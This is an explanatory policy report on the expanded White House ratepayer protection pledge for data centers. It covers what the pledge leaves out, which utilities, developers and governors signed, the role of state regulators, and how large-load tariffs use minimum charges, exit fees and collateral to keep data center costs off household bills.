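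Promising to continue an existing practice can still be useful if it makes the practice harder to abandon. The energy security group SAFE welcomed the expansion on the grounds that protecting ratepayers requires a commitment from those who shape rates as well as from those who build data centers. It urged the utilities to "follow through". A utility without a large-load tariff could most obviously do that by proposing one, but the published pledge does not require it.

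### What the pledge leaves out

Neither the five commitments nor the Addendum defines a data center cost. "Full cost" might mean only the extra cost a data center causes, or it might include a share of the utility's existing plants and lines. In the earlier hypothetical, the extra cost was $200 million a year. If the data center paid the same average rate as everyone else, it would pay $240 million a year, because it would also contribute to the existing system. A utility could defend either number as the full cost, and the $40 million difference would affect everyone else's bills.

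The pledge also sets no baseline for judging whether a data center has raised bills. The same hypothetical utility starts with annual costs of $1 billion and a rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

- Suppose storm repairs add $50 million to its costs, while a data center pays $40 million more than it costs to serve. Other customers' rate rises to 10.1 cents. Their bills have gone up, but without the data center they would be paying 10.5 cents.
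- Suppose instead that cheaper fuel saves the utility $50 million, while the data center pays $30 million less than it costs to serve. The rate falls to 9.8 cents. Bills have gone down, but households are subsidizing the data center, and without it they would be paying 9.5 cents.

So this year's bill should be compared with an estimate of what customers would have paid without the data center. Comparing it with last year's bill would give the wrong answer in both examples. The pledge doesn't assign anyone to make the estimate.

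The pledge also sets no deadlines, so a utility could sign in July 2026 and take years to propose a separate rate. Utilities don't have to report how many data centers they serve, what those data centers pay or what they cost, so the public would have little way of checking their progress. The commitment on power supply covers "new energy demands", which seems to leave out the power that existing data centers use.

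The published text of the pledge doesn't mention water, although Plautz and colleagues described the pledge in their news coverage as committing developers to pay their fair share for water as well as energy.

A South Carolina bill, H. 5215, is much more specific than the White House pledge. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, describes the bill in *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*. The bill would prohibit utilities from charging one class of customers for the extra costs that a large customer causes. It would also require financial security, contracts approved by the state commission, and minimum payments for at least 20 years. As of 5 August, it had not become law.

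### Is there a promise that bills will fall?

The pledge contains no promise to freeze rates or cut them by a specific amount. The closest it comes to promising savings is in the main text and the Addendum, where signers agree to "lower electricity costs for consumers in the long term", without saying by how much or by when. AARP told its readers not to expect an immediate rebate or reduction, and pointed out that fuel prices and storm repairs could still raise their bills.

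In its July release, the White House said the pledge's goal was to ensure that data center growth "will not raise electricity bills". Trump went further the same day, saying that bills "will actually come down" and telling the audience, "we're giving you automatic protection", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats. Boak (2026) wrote in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* that it was unclear whether the power data centers generate for themselves would outweigh the growth in demand.

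The strongest wording is in the March proclamation, where the White House declared that the technology companies "guarantee" that households will not pay more for electricity because of data centers. The pledge those companies signed does not contain the word "guarantee". The EPA repeated the claim on 23 July, but wrote that "signatories guarantee" this result. It was describing the March proclamation, when the only signatories were seven technology companies. By the time anyone read the release, the signatories included Duke Energy and more than a hundred cooperatives, and a customer of any of them could reasonably think that their local utility had guaranteed that data centers would not raise their bill.

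The settlement that Duke Energy Carolinas reached that week would raise residential rates in North Carolina by about 9.5% over two years if the commission approves it, according to the attorney general's office. Duke described the increase as an average of 3.7% a year across all classes of customers. The increase would not necessarily break the pledge, which concerns only the costs that data centers cause. To tell whether it did, someone would need to know how much of the increase comes from data centers, and Duke did not have to publish that figure in order to sign.

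## How does the utilities' promise depend on data center companies, governors and regulators?

A utility that signed the pledge can ask a data center to pay its full costs, but it can rarely make that happen alone. The data center company has to accept the terms, and if the utility is investor-owned, a state commission has to approve them. Governors can sign or veto the laws that commissions apply, and in many states they appoint the commissioners, but they don't vote on individual rates.

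Data center companies and 23 governors have signed too. No state commission has, although commissions decide the rates that most Americans pay.

### One project, from request to approval

In the earlier hypothetical, a data center adds $200 million a year to its utility's costs, and covering them takes a rate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a developer plans to build the data center and rent it to a hyperscaler, the utility is investor-owned, and all three companies and the governor have signed the pledge.

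1. The developer asks the utility for power. By signing, it agreed to pay the full cost, but at this stage nobody knows what the full cost is.
2. The utility's engineers study what the project needs, and the two companies negotiate a contract. Having signed, the utility should hold out for 8 cents. But it also wants the business, and the developer can still take the project to another state.
3. The utility asks the state commission to approve the contract or a new tariff. Consumer advocates and other large customers can argue for changes. The commission can approve the proposal, amend it or reject it, whatever the companies have pledged.
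4. The governor may have appointed some of the commissioners years earlier, and can push for a law that changes how they decide the next case. This case is out of the governor's hands.

Now suppose the commission disagrees with the utility about who should pay for a shared power line, and sets the rate at 6 cents. The utility has to charge that rate, and the developer pays every bill. All the signatories have arguably done what they could, yet other customers still pay $50 million a year of the data center's costs. The developer could offer to pay more, but only if it thought the commission had mistakenly set the rate too low.

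Most cooperatives and public power utilities skip the state commission, which makes the process shorter.

### Why the pledge needed developers

The technology companies that signed in March rent some of their data centers from developers. EdgeCore, a developer that has since signed, says it builds and operates campuses for the world's largest cloud and internet companies. In Wisconsin, the developer QTS has its own arrangement with the utility Alliant Energy. The White House cited that arrangement in July as an example of data center companies covering all their energy and infrastructure costs.

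Equinix and Digital Realty also rent space in the same building to many smaller tenants. Those tenants will never negotiate with a utility, so only the landlord can promise to pay for the building's power.

The developer's promise matters most if a tenant leaves. Suppose the developer signs a 15-year contract with a minimum charge of $160 million a year, and the hyperscaler moves out after five years. The utility will bill the developer for the remaining $1.6 billion. The hyperscaler promised to pay the rates it negotiated whether or not it used the electricity, but here it negotiated a lease rather than electricity rates, so under the March pledge nobody had clearly promised to pay the $1.6 billion.

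Adding developers fixes that on paper, but a developer may set up a separate company for each project. If that company owns little except an empty data center, the utility may not be able to collect what it is owed. A deposit or a guarantee from the parent company would protect other customers better than a signature, but the pledge requires neither.

Like the utilities, developers mostly described the pledge as something they already did. EdgeCore's chief executive, Lee Kestler, said signing reflected "the work EdgeCore has already been doing", and the company says it funds generation as well as power lines. Vantage Data Centers (2026) wrote that "companies creating new energy demand should pay" for the infrastructure that serves it. That wording leaves some room to argue over whether a landlord or its tenant should pay, since the tenant's servers create most of the demand.

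Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has an unusually full set of signatures. The Loudoun Chamber of Commerce named 12 members that build or use data centers, including Amazon, Digital Realty, Equinix and QTS, along with the utility Dominion. (Its announcement says that 13 members committed to "paying for their own energy needs", which seems to count Dominion, the company selling the energy.)

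### What if the utility signed and its customer did not?

A data center company that hasn't signed the pledge owes only what its contract and the utility's tariff require. Apple, for example, runs large data centers and was not on the White House's list in November. A strong tariff may make the customer's promise unnecessary, because it applies to every customer above a certain size. A utility without one has to negotiate, and a customer that never agreed to pay the full cost can bargain harder.

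A customer that signed the pledge may still resist binding rules. Matthew Freedman, an attorney at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the technology companies signing the pledge were opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises". The pledge doesn't require signatories to support legislation, so the companies weren't breaking it, but their opposition makes it harder for California's utilities and regulators to put the same promise into law.

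A company can also support the principle but oppose a particular bill. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the original version of the federal Ratepayer Protection Act. States Newsroom reported that after a House committee narrowed the bill to data centers, the coalition objected that other growing industries can raise costs too. That is a reasonable point about rates, but it doesn't explain the opposition in California.

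The utilities' promises could conflict with those of the data center companies. The companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" their power, but in many states only the local utility may sell electricity to a customer. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance told NOTUS that he was waiting to see how the utilities that signed would handle this part of the pledge. A utility could buy the power on the customer's behalf, or it could insist on building the plant itself and earning a return on it.

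State law often determines how much a utility's promise matters. Oklahoma passed Senate Bill 480, which supports large users that build or contract for power plants at or near their own facilities. In Texas, according to the White House, the developer Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene entirely from its own gas generation and batteries. Such a project depends much less on the local utility's promise.

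### Which governors signed?

The 23 governors who signed are all Republicans. In ten of their states, the governor does not normally choose the utility commissioners.

| Who chooses the commissioners | Governors who signed |
|---|---|
| Voters | Kay Ivey (Alabama), Brian Kemp (Georgia), Jeff Landry (Louisiana), Tate Reeves (Mississippi), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Jim Pillen (Nebraska), Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota), Kevin Stitt (Oklahoma), Larry Rhoden (South Dakota) |
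| The legislature | Henry McMaster (South Carolina) |
| The governor, at least in part | Mike Dunleavy (Alaska), Sarah Sanders (Arkansas), Brad Little (Idaho), Mike Braun (Indiana), Kim Reynolds (Iowa), Mike Kehoe (Missouri), Joe Lombardo (Nevada), Mike DeWine (Ohio), Bill Lee (Tennessee), Greg Abbott (Texas), Spencer Cox (Utah), Patrick Morrisey (West Virginia), Mark Gordon (Wyoming) |

States Newsroom reported that the other three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont, "declined to sign". Straight Arrow News' *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more* says only that they had not signed. Neither outlet gives a reason. DeSantis probably did not object to the goal, since he signed a state law on the same subject in May.

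No Democratic governor signed, and the White House seems to have made no general effort to recruit Democrats, judging by the accounts Guillén reported. Only the offices of Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland have said on the record that the governors weren't invited.

Of the 13 governors in the PJM region, only those of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia signed the pledge. The other nine states have Democratic governors. The White House may have assumed that Democrats would refuse, though it had some reason to think they would not. All 13 governors had signed the January agreement with the administration, and Tomich and Plautz (2026), in *Trump's data center pledge echoes efforts by Dem governors*, noted in March that Democratic governors had been making much the same demand of technology companies for months.

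State legislators' role in the expansion is unclear. White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers and the EPA both included them when describing it, but the White House lists none as signatories. Their absence matters because legislators write the laws that commissions have to follow.

### What can a governor do?

Even a governor who appoints every member of the commission that sets electricity prices can't tell them how to decide a case, and commissioners usually serve fixed terms. States Newsroom therefore overstated governors' power when it wrote that some "manage" these commissions. Where voters elect the commissioners, the commission may not share the governor's politics. In November 2025, Georgians elected two Democrats to their five-member commission while Kemp, a Republican, was governor. In Nebraska, where public power utilities and cooperatives serve the whole state, the state commission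 doesn't set retail electricity rates.

A governor has more influence over legislation, with the power to propose data center bills, sign them or stop them. State legislators had filed more than 300 such bills in 30 states by 20 February, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). Eighteen of the bills would require a separate rate class for large users. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a bill that would have created the country's first statewide moratorium on new data centers.

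Shapiro has gone further than most of the governors who signed the pledge. In June, he announced standards that would make developers pay the full cost of new power plants built for them. His administration wants to write the standards into law and make them a condition of Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption for data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the exemption is projected to cost the state more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 fiscal year. The risk of losing a tax break that large would give developers a strong reason to comply, and the state could apply the condition without waiting for a rate case.

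By comparison, the governors who signed promised little in public. The White House collected statements from five of them, in which none named a law or rule they would pursue. Landry described what the pledge "demands" of tech companies. In a separate release, the Idaho Governor's Office listed Little's priorities, the first of which was that new, energy-intensive developments should pay for the generation and transmission they need, but did not say how Idaho would make them pay.

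Governors also recruit data centers, which can give them a reason not to support terms that might send a project to a neighboring state. At the EPA event, Landry said that an agreement between Richland Parish and Meta had brought in enough revenue to give local teachers five-figure bonuses.

The governors' commitments may also be short-lived, because they promised to act in their "respective positions" and nothing in the pledge binds their successors. Several of them, including Kemp, DeWine and Lee, had reached their term limits and were due to leave office in January 2027.

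### How much does the governor's signature change?

Comparing states suggests the pledge changes fairly little. The table gives examples of utilities on the White House's list, not every signatory in each state.

| State | Utilities that signed | Did the governor sign? | Who chooses the commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Georgia Power | Yes | Voters |
| Louisiana | Entergy, Cleco | Yes | Voters |
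| Indiana | Indiana Michigan Power, NiSource | Yes | Governor |
| California | Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison, Sempra | No | Governor |
| Virginia | Dominion, Appalachian Power | No | Legislature |
| Florida | NextEra, Duke, TECO | No | Governor |
| Michigan | DTE, Consumers Energy | No | Governor |

In Georgia, the utility and Governor Kemp both signed the pledge, but this year the legislature considered and did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for large data centers' electricity costs. Klaus and MacCarthy say the bill would also have protected customers if a utility built for demand that later disappeared. Backing a bill like that was probably the most useful thing Kemp could have done under the pledge, but his term ends just as the next regular session begins.

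In Louisiana, the utility (Entergy), the customer (Meta) and Governor Landry all signed the pledge. But in August 2025, before the pledge existed, the state's elected commission approved new gas plants to serve Meta's Richland Parish data center. If the terms turn out to be too generous to Meta, the three signatories would have to go back to the commission to change them.

A governor's signature could matter more in Indiana, because Braun appoints the commissioners and they are likely to have many more data center cases to decide. Developers have proposed about five dozen large AI data centers in the state over the past two years, according to a consumer group's tracker cited in *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge* (Bonilla Muñiz, 2026). Braun could consider the pledge each time he fills a seat, though he could have done so without signing it.

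Among the states whose governors did not sign, Virginia may have the strongest rules. In November 2025, its commission created a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts of at least 14 years, put up collateral, and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, even if they use less power. Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's commission, thinks Virginia may need to adjust the rates further to cover all the costs of data centers. But the protections Dominion's customers already have don't depend on the governor's signature, and the governor doesn't choose the commissioners.

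California is further behind because its 2025 law only tells the commission to assess whether data centers are shifting costs to other customers, without requiring a remedy. The state's three big investor-owned electric companies have joined the pledge, either directly or through their parent companies. Gavin Newsom did not sign it, but signing a stronger law would have done more for ratepayers. Texas has a similar gap, even though Abbott signed the pledge. Its legislature made large users pay the up-front costs of connecting to the grid but rejected a requirement for separate tariffs, which the pledge tells companies to negotiate.

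Florida's customers have the law that DeSantis signed, whether or not he joined the pledge. In Michigan, the White House credits the pledge with savings from DTE's agreements with Google and Oracle. The governor, Gretchen Whitmer, did not sign the pledge, but those agreements, whatever their value, did not depend on her doing so.

### Have state regulators joined?

No state commission has joined the pledge. The White House's claim that regulators are committed seems to rest on the governors, whom its page describes as those "who set rules". The EPA similarly said the pledge now covered "the States that regulate both" utilities and developers. SAFE then repeated the claim, welcoming an expansion to "utilities, governors, and state regulators".

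Responding to the original pledge on 5 March, the commissions' national body, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC, 2026), thanked Trump for his efforts and for recognizing that states and their commissions are responsible for rates and contract terms that prevent cost shifting. Its president, Ann Rendahl of Washington State's commission, offered to work with federal officials and technology companies. She did not endorse the five commitments or say that any commission would adopt them.

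Rendahl may have read some of that recognition into the pledge. The White House text never mentions commissions. It says companies will negotiate rates with "relevant state governments", but a commission usually rules on rates instead of negotiating them.

The day after NARUC's statement, four Democratic senators wrote to Rendahl urging the association's members to protect households and small businesses themselves. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the pledge "vague and insufficient" and said the letter outlined steps that commissions could take instead.

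NARUC came closest to making a promise on 18 June, after FERC issued orders on connecting large users to the grid. FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifting, Latitude Media reported. NARUC replied that states "remain committed to ensuring the appropriate allocation of costs across all customer classes". Commissions are already supposed to do this, and it doesn't guarantee that other customers will pay nothing toward data centers. NARUC's statement came five weeks before the White House said regulators were on board.

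NARUC seems to have said nothing publicly about the July expansion, and its *Press Releases* page lists nothing about it from 22 July to early October. On 22 July, the day before the EPA event, NARUC announced that its committees had put forward a resolution reaffirming "evidence-based, case-specific" ratemaking and the authority of state commissions. The timing was probably a coincidence, since NARUC was holding its summer meeting that week. In August, it publicized a new framework to help commissions, governors' staffs and legislatures plan together for large users.

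Commissions have a good reason not to sign the pledge. In a rate case, they act somewhat like courts, weighing each side's evidence. If a commission had already promised the president that data centers would pay every cost, a data center company could argue that it had prejudged the case. A commission can avoid that problem by making a general rule through its normal process. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that NARUC or an independent body write a model tariff for commissions to adapt. A model tariff would probably be more useful than a signature because, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted, the pledge moves costs that all customers traditionally shared onto data centers but provides no guidance on how to do it.

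OK Energy Today's *Corporation Commissioner Kim David commends President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reported that David, chairman of the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, praised the idea soon after the State of the Union address. By then, the commission had ordered the state's utilities to develop tariffs that make large users pay for the generation and grid upgrades they need. OGE Energy and Governor Stitt signed the pledge in July, but the commission had not yet decided on OGE's proposed tariff. David's praise for the principle didn't settle whether the tariff's numbers were right.

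The White House's claim is more accurate for cooperatives and public power utilities, because most of them set their own rates and so in effect regulate themselves. Kentucky is one exception. Its state commission regulates many cooperatives, including Big Rivers Electric and East Kentucky Power, which both signed the pledge.

The Tennessee Valley Authority comes closest to being a regulator in the usual sense. Its board, appointed by the president, sets the authority's own rates, and the authority also regulates what local utilities charge when they resell its power. One of those utilities, Middle Tennessee Electric, is also on the White House's list, so its customers are served by a local utility that has joined the pledge and a power supplier that has joined too and also regulates their rates.

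## How can a utility keep data center costs off household bills?

The main tool is a large-load tariff, which several signatories cited when they joined. A strong tariff makes a data center pay for its own connection and for most of the capacity it ordered, even if it never uses that capacity. These tariffs protect households best when a project shrinks, fails or leaves. They do less when a data center stays for decades at too low a rate, because the rate depends on how the utility divides its shared costs.

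A tariff is legally binding, according to *Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2025), a guide from the energy research group RMI. Most large-load tariffs combine several of the terms below.

| Term | What the data center has to do | Cost shift it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Take the special tariff if it is big enough | Others carrying the risk when a huge customer gets ordinary terms |
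| Separate customer class | Pay rates based on what very large users cost | Others sharing costs that those users cause |
| Upfront payment | Pay for its connection before service starts | Others paying for equipment that only it uses |
| Contract length | Commit for a decade or more | Others paying for its equipment after a few years |
| Minimum charge | Pay for most of its contracted capacity, used or not | Others filling the gap when a project is smaller than planned |
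| Exit fee | Pay some or all of the remaining charges if it leaves early | Others taking over the rest of its contract |
| Collateral | Post cash or a guarantee | Others covering its debts if it goes bankrupt |
| Own-power terms | Supply or fund power, and pay for backup | Others paying for power plants built for it |

### Which customers does the tariff cover?

Thresholds for large-load tariffs range from 1 to 500 megawatts and average about 50, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*, which analyzes a public database of the tariffs. A threshold that is too high exempts sizable data centers, and one that is too low includes ordinary factories.

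*Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's final order of 30 April, sets out a model tariff that the state's utilities can adapt but don't have to adopt. The tariff applies to customers of at least 50 megawatts at one site or 100 megawatts across several. PPL, which signed the pledge that July, had asked for either exceptions or a threshold of 200 megawatts. It argued that a lower threshold would discourage other industries from investing, and that a utility that only delivers power has less to lose when a customer leaves than one that has built a power plant for it. The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 megawatts for the larger utilities. The commission kept its original thresholds, agreeing with environmental groups that higher ones could miss customers that strain the grid.

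PPL's point about power plants is good, but it supports smaller deposits more than it supports exempting a 150-megawatt data center altogether.

A company could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project into smaller ones, which is why many tariffs add up the demand of all the sites a company owns. Indiana Michigan Power's tariff applies at 70 megawatts for a single site or 150 megawatts for a company's sites combined, so it still would not cover a company with two 60-megawatt sites. The Philadelphia utility PECO, a subsidiary of Exelon, asked Pennsylvania's commission to avoid a similar gap by using 50 megawatts for both thresholds, but the commission declined.

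Once the tariff covers a data center, the utility can put it in a separate customer class and work out what that class costs to serve. RMI notes that a class based on size is easier to defend in court than one based on a customer's industry. Most utilities have based theirs on size, though AEP Ohio's tariff applies only to data centers.

Putting data centers in a separate rate class doesn't guarantee the right rate. *Large Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026), a consultants' memo for New Mexico's utility regulator, describes a flaw in a common method. Some utilities divide the cost of their power plants among customer classes by how much each class uses in the single busiest hour of the year. A data center that correctly guesses the hour and runs its backup generators then could avoid paying for plants it relies on for the rest of the year. Households can't do that, so they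 would pay more.

The alternative is to model the whole system's costs with and without the data center and charge the data center the difference. But there is no agreed way to decide how much of a new power plant's cost to assign to one customer when demand is growing for other reasons too. Whited and colleagues also point out that a customer paying only the extra cost would pay nothing toward the existing system, which it also uses. They think large customers should pay toward both, which in the earlier hypothetical would mean a charge closer to $240 million a year than $200 million.

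Regulators are still working out how to keep data center costs off household bills. Michigan's commission has ordered Consumers Energy, DTE and Indiana Michigan Power to compare six methods in their next rate cases. Utility Dive reported that the settlement behind Indiana Michigan Power's Indiana tariff left the division of costs to later proceedings. That tariff has strong terms for customers that leave, but it doesn't settle whether those that stay pay enough. Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, has gone further by adding a charge based on the cost of new capacity. Staff at the Kansas commission estimate that its large-load customers will pay 7% to 10% more than existing industrial customers.

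### Who pays for the new wires?

The simplest costs to assign are those of equipment that only the data center uses, such as its own substation. Whited and colleagues recommend that the data center pay for all of it in advance. Many utilities instead give new customers a discount on the connection, based on the revenue the utility expects to collect from them later. That works well enough for a new house, but with a data center, other customers may have to cover the discount if the revenue never comes.

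Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the signatories, has had an interim rule since July 2025 that makes customers connecting to its high-voltage lines pay upfront the full initial cost of the facilities needed to serve them. California's commission put off deciding how much of that money the utility should later refund. Other customers would take on any cost the utility refunds, and would depend on the data center's bills to cover it.

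Costs are harder to assign for upgrades to the shared grid. Under the strictest approach, called a "but for" test, the data center pays the whole cost of any upgrade the utility would not have built if the data center had never connected, even if the upgrade also helps a nearby town.

Pennsylvania's commission used a softer version of the "but for" test in its November 2025 draft model tariff. A customer that triggered a new line would contribute to the line's cost only if the customer received more than half of the benefit. If a data center triggered a $100 million line and got 40% of the benefit, it would owe the full $100 million under a strict "but for" test. It would owe nothing extra under the draft's rule, and all customers would pay for the line through ordinary rates.

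Even the strict test doesn't charge a data center for making a utility build a line early. Suppose a data center causes a utility to build a line in 2028 that it had planned for 2035. Because the utility would have built the line anyway, the data center pays nothing under the test, and other customers start paying for the line seven years early. If financing costs 7% a year, a $100 million line would cost them about $7 million in each of those years. Whited and colleagues found no documented case of a regulator applying the test to an upgrade that a customer had only brought forward.

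### What if the data center uses less power than it ordered?

Suppose a data center contracts for 500 megawatts and agrees to pay $10 a month for each kilowatt it uses, to cover the cost of having the capacity ready. The utility builds for 500 megawatts and budgets for $5 million a month. But the data center fills only part of its building and uses 40% of the capacity, so it pays $2 million a month. If the utility recovers the whole $3 million shortfall from a million households, their bills rise by an average of $3 a month.

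| Minimum charge | Data center pays each month | Shortfall | Cost per household each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $3 million | $3.00 |
| 60% of contracted capacity | $3 million | $2 million | $2.00 |
| 80% | $4 million | $1 million | $1.00 |
| 85% | $4.25 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 |
| 90% | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.50 |

An 85% minimum removes three quarters of the shortfall, but households still pay something. In practice businesses would share the cost, and the utility might be able to sell the spare capacity to someone else. Shareholders might also carry the loss until the next rate case.

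Two other terms can weaken the minimum charge. The first is the ramp-up period, which gives data centers several years to reach full size. AEP Ohio lets them start at 50% of their eventual capacity and rise to 90% in the fourth year. That is reasonable for a building that fills up gradually, but the utility may have to build much of the equipment before the first year begins.

The other is the right to reduce the contract. After five years, an Indiana Michigan Power customer can cut its contracted capacity by up to 20% without a fee if it gives 42 months' notice, according to Utility Dive. In the example, a 20% cut would reduce the contract to 400 megawatts. With that utility's 80% minimum, the data center would pay $3.2 million a month, and the cost per household would rise from $1.00 to $1.80 unless the utility used the notice period to find another customer. Dominion also allows a 20%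 cut without a fee, plus another 30% if a different customer takes over the capacity. Consumers Energy allows only one cut of 10%, with four years' notice.

### What if it leaves altogether?

Ordinary commercial and industrial customers often sign contracts of one to three years, but Whited and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 years for very large customers. A long contract is useful only if it is expensive to break, which is why there is an exit fee.

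A customer that leaves Consumers Energy early owes the minimum bill for every remaining month, although the utility must try to reduce that amount by reselling the capacity, according to National Law Review. The hypothetical data center would owe $255 million if it left with five years to go and had an 85% minimum. Indiana Michigan Power's exit fee looks smaller, at 36 months of minimum charges, but its customers must also give 42 months' notice. They presumably keep paying during that time, so the difference between the two utilities' charges may be smaller than it looks.

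Collateral protects a utility if a customer can't pay its exit fee, for example because the developer set up a separate company that owns nothing but an empty data center. Dominion will require collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt from customers that sign contracts from January 2027 onward, or $750 million for a 500-megawatt project. Good credit can reduce that by up to 70%, to as little as $225 million, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral in each year of the contract.

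Some utilities relax their collateral requirements for wealthy customers. AEP Ohio asks for a guarantee or collateral worth half of the minimum charges over the full contract, but exempts companies with strong credit ratings and cash of more than ten times that amount. Most of the hyperscalers would probably qualify. Waiving the requirement is a reasonable risk with a company like Microsoft, but credit ratings can change during a 12-year contract. Whited and colleagues prefer cash or a bank's letter of credit.

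Financial commitments also seem to discourage speculative requests. AEP Ohio told its regulator in February 2026 that data centers had requested 30,000 megawatts but signed contracts for only 5,642 once it required legal and financial commitments. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real and moved to places with easier terms. Still, building for all 30,000 megawatts could have left the utility's customers with a large bill.

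### What if it brings its own power?

A data center that supplies some of its own power can reduce how much the utility needs to build. Google, for example, is to transfer power plant capacity to Indiana Michigan Power to support its Fort Wayne data center, according to testimony summarized by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). Google would remain on the utility's large-load tariff, so it would still owe the minimum charge. Georgia Power lets large customers propose their own power projects, which must be at least as good a deal overall as the average project the utility has chosen itself.

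Building a power plant next to a data center still leaves some risk for other customers. If the plant breaks down on a hot afternoon, the data center may suddenly need the grid for all its power. The utility must either keep enough capacity ready and charge the data center for it, or have the right to cut the data center off. AEP Ohio takes the second approach and requires data centers with their own generation to reduce their power use immediately if that generation drops.

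Pennsylvania's model tariff applies to customers with large enough demand, without subtracting the power they generate on site. The commission said customers with on-site generation may still deserve a lower minimum charge or a lower charge for backup power. That would be fair if they need less from the grid, but if the discount is too large, households will pay to keep backup power ready for data centers.

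### What do the signatories' tariffs require?

The table shows six tariffs that regulators had approved before July 2026. Most details come from the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), which looks at how other states deal with utilities that build for customers who never arrive. CoBank is the source for PPL Electric Utilities and Indiana Michigan Power's minimum charge.

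| Utility | Approved | Contract | Minimum charge | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | February 2025 | 12 years, after a ramp-up of up to 5 | 80% | 24 months of bills, excluding fuel |
| AEP Ohio | July 2025 | 12 years, including a 4-year ramp-up | 85% | Half of all minimum charges |
| Consumers Energy | November 2025 | 15 years | 80% | Half of the exit fee |
| Dominion, in Virginia | November 2025 | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 | 85% for the grid, 60% for generation | $1.5 million per megawatt |
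| Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (PPL) | February 2026 | 15 years | 80% | 12 to 24 months of service |
| PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania | By July 2026 | 10 years, including a 5-year ramp-up | 80% of planned use, until it has covered its upgrades | Required |

Minimum charges set at the same percentage can protect against quite different losses. AEP Ohio and PPL's Pennsylvania utility deliver power but don't own the plants that generate it, so their minimum charges mainly cover what they spend on the grid. Indiana Michigan Power and the Kentucky utilities also own power plants, so they have more to recover if a customer leaves.

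A tariff can change a lot before a regulator approves it, as Indiana Michigan Power's did. In July 2024 the company asked for 20-year contracts and a 90% minimum for customers above 150 megawatts, according to a legal notice in the News-Banner, an Indiana newspaper. It then negotiated a settlement with consumer advocates, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition. The settlement shortened the contracts to 12 years and cut the minimum to 80%, but it covered more customers by lowering the threshold for a single site to 70 megawatts. The new terms were still much stronger than the old ones, which had a minimum contract of two years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*.

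(The New Mexico survey gives the approved minimum as 90%. That seems to be a mistake, since it matches the original request, and both CoBank and the Indianapolis newspaper give 80%.)

When OGE Energy signed the pledge, its utility, Oklahoma Gas & Electric, was still waiting for a decision on its June 2026 proposal. Judging by Indiana, the terms could change a lot before they reach a customer's contract.

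Terms vary even more across the country. Pennsylvania's draft model tariff proposed contracts of only five years, Oregon's law requires at least ten, and Kentucky Power requires 20 for its largest customers. Colorado's regulator adopted guiding principles that include an exit fee covering 75% of a customer's planned needs for the rest of a 15-year contract. Dominion charges customers that leave early all of their remaining minimum payments. The Data Center Coalition has complained that these differences slow development. A utility with strict terms could also lose a project to a neighbor with looser ones.

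### What happens when the contract ends?

The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission concluded that the strongest of these tariffs could leave the state's ratepayers "fully insulated" from the cost of failed projects. That seems too optimistic, because grid equipment usually lasts much longer than the contracts.

Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and substations for a data center and recovers the cost in equal amounts over 40 years, or $10 million a year. (This excludes the utility's return on its investment.) When a 12-year contract ends, the utility has recovered $120 million and still has $280 million, or 70% of the cost, to recover. If the data center then leaves, it owes no exit fee, and the utility will try to recover the money from its remaining customers. A 20-year contract would leave 50% unrecovered, and a 10-year contract would leave 75%.

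The data center may well stay after its contract ends, and some tariffs make it more likely that other customers will be protected if it does. Dominion's minimum charges continue for as long as the customer keeps taking service after that. In Missouri, Ameren's contracts renew for five years at a time unless the customer gives three years' notice. If a data center leaves, another customer might want the same site and power lines.

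A utility that loses a data center would most need a replacement customer in a downturn, when other data centers could be closing too. CoBank cites a McKinsey estimate that about 65% of global investment in data centers through 2030 will go on servers and storage, which companies can move. It also points to the mills and car plants that closed from the 1970s to the 1990s. Utilities had built equipment just for them, and often recovered the remaining cost from households and small businesses.

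A utility can reduce this risk by making the data center pay upfront, which leaves nothing to recover later, or by spreading the cost over the length of the contract instead of the life of the equipment. In the example, the second option would mean recovering about $33 million a year for 12 years. The data center's rate would have to include those higher payments, or the faster schedule would raise everyone's bills sooner.

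NIPSCO, an Indiana utility owned by the signatory NiSource, asked its regulator to approve special depreciation rates for power plants and transmission equipment that would serve a single data center customer (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026). It also proposed buying power for that customer from a separate company, NIPSCO Generation. Keeping these costs separate from the rest of the business should make it easier to see who is paying for them.

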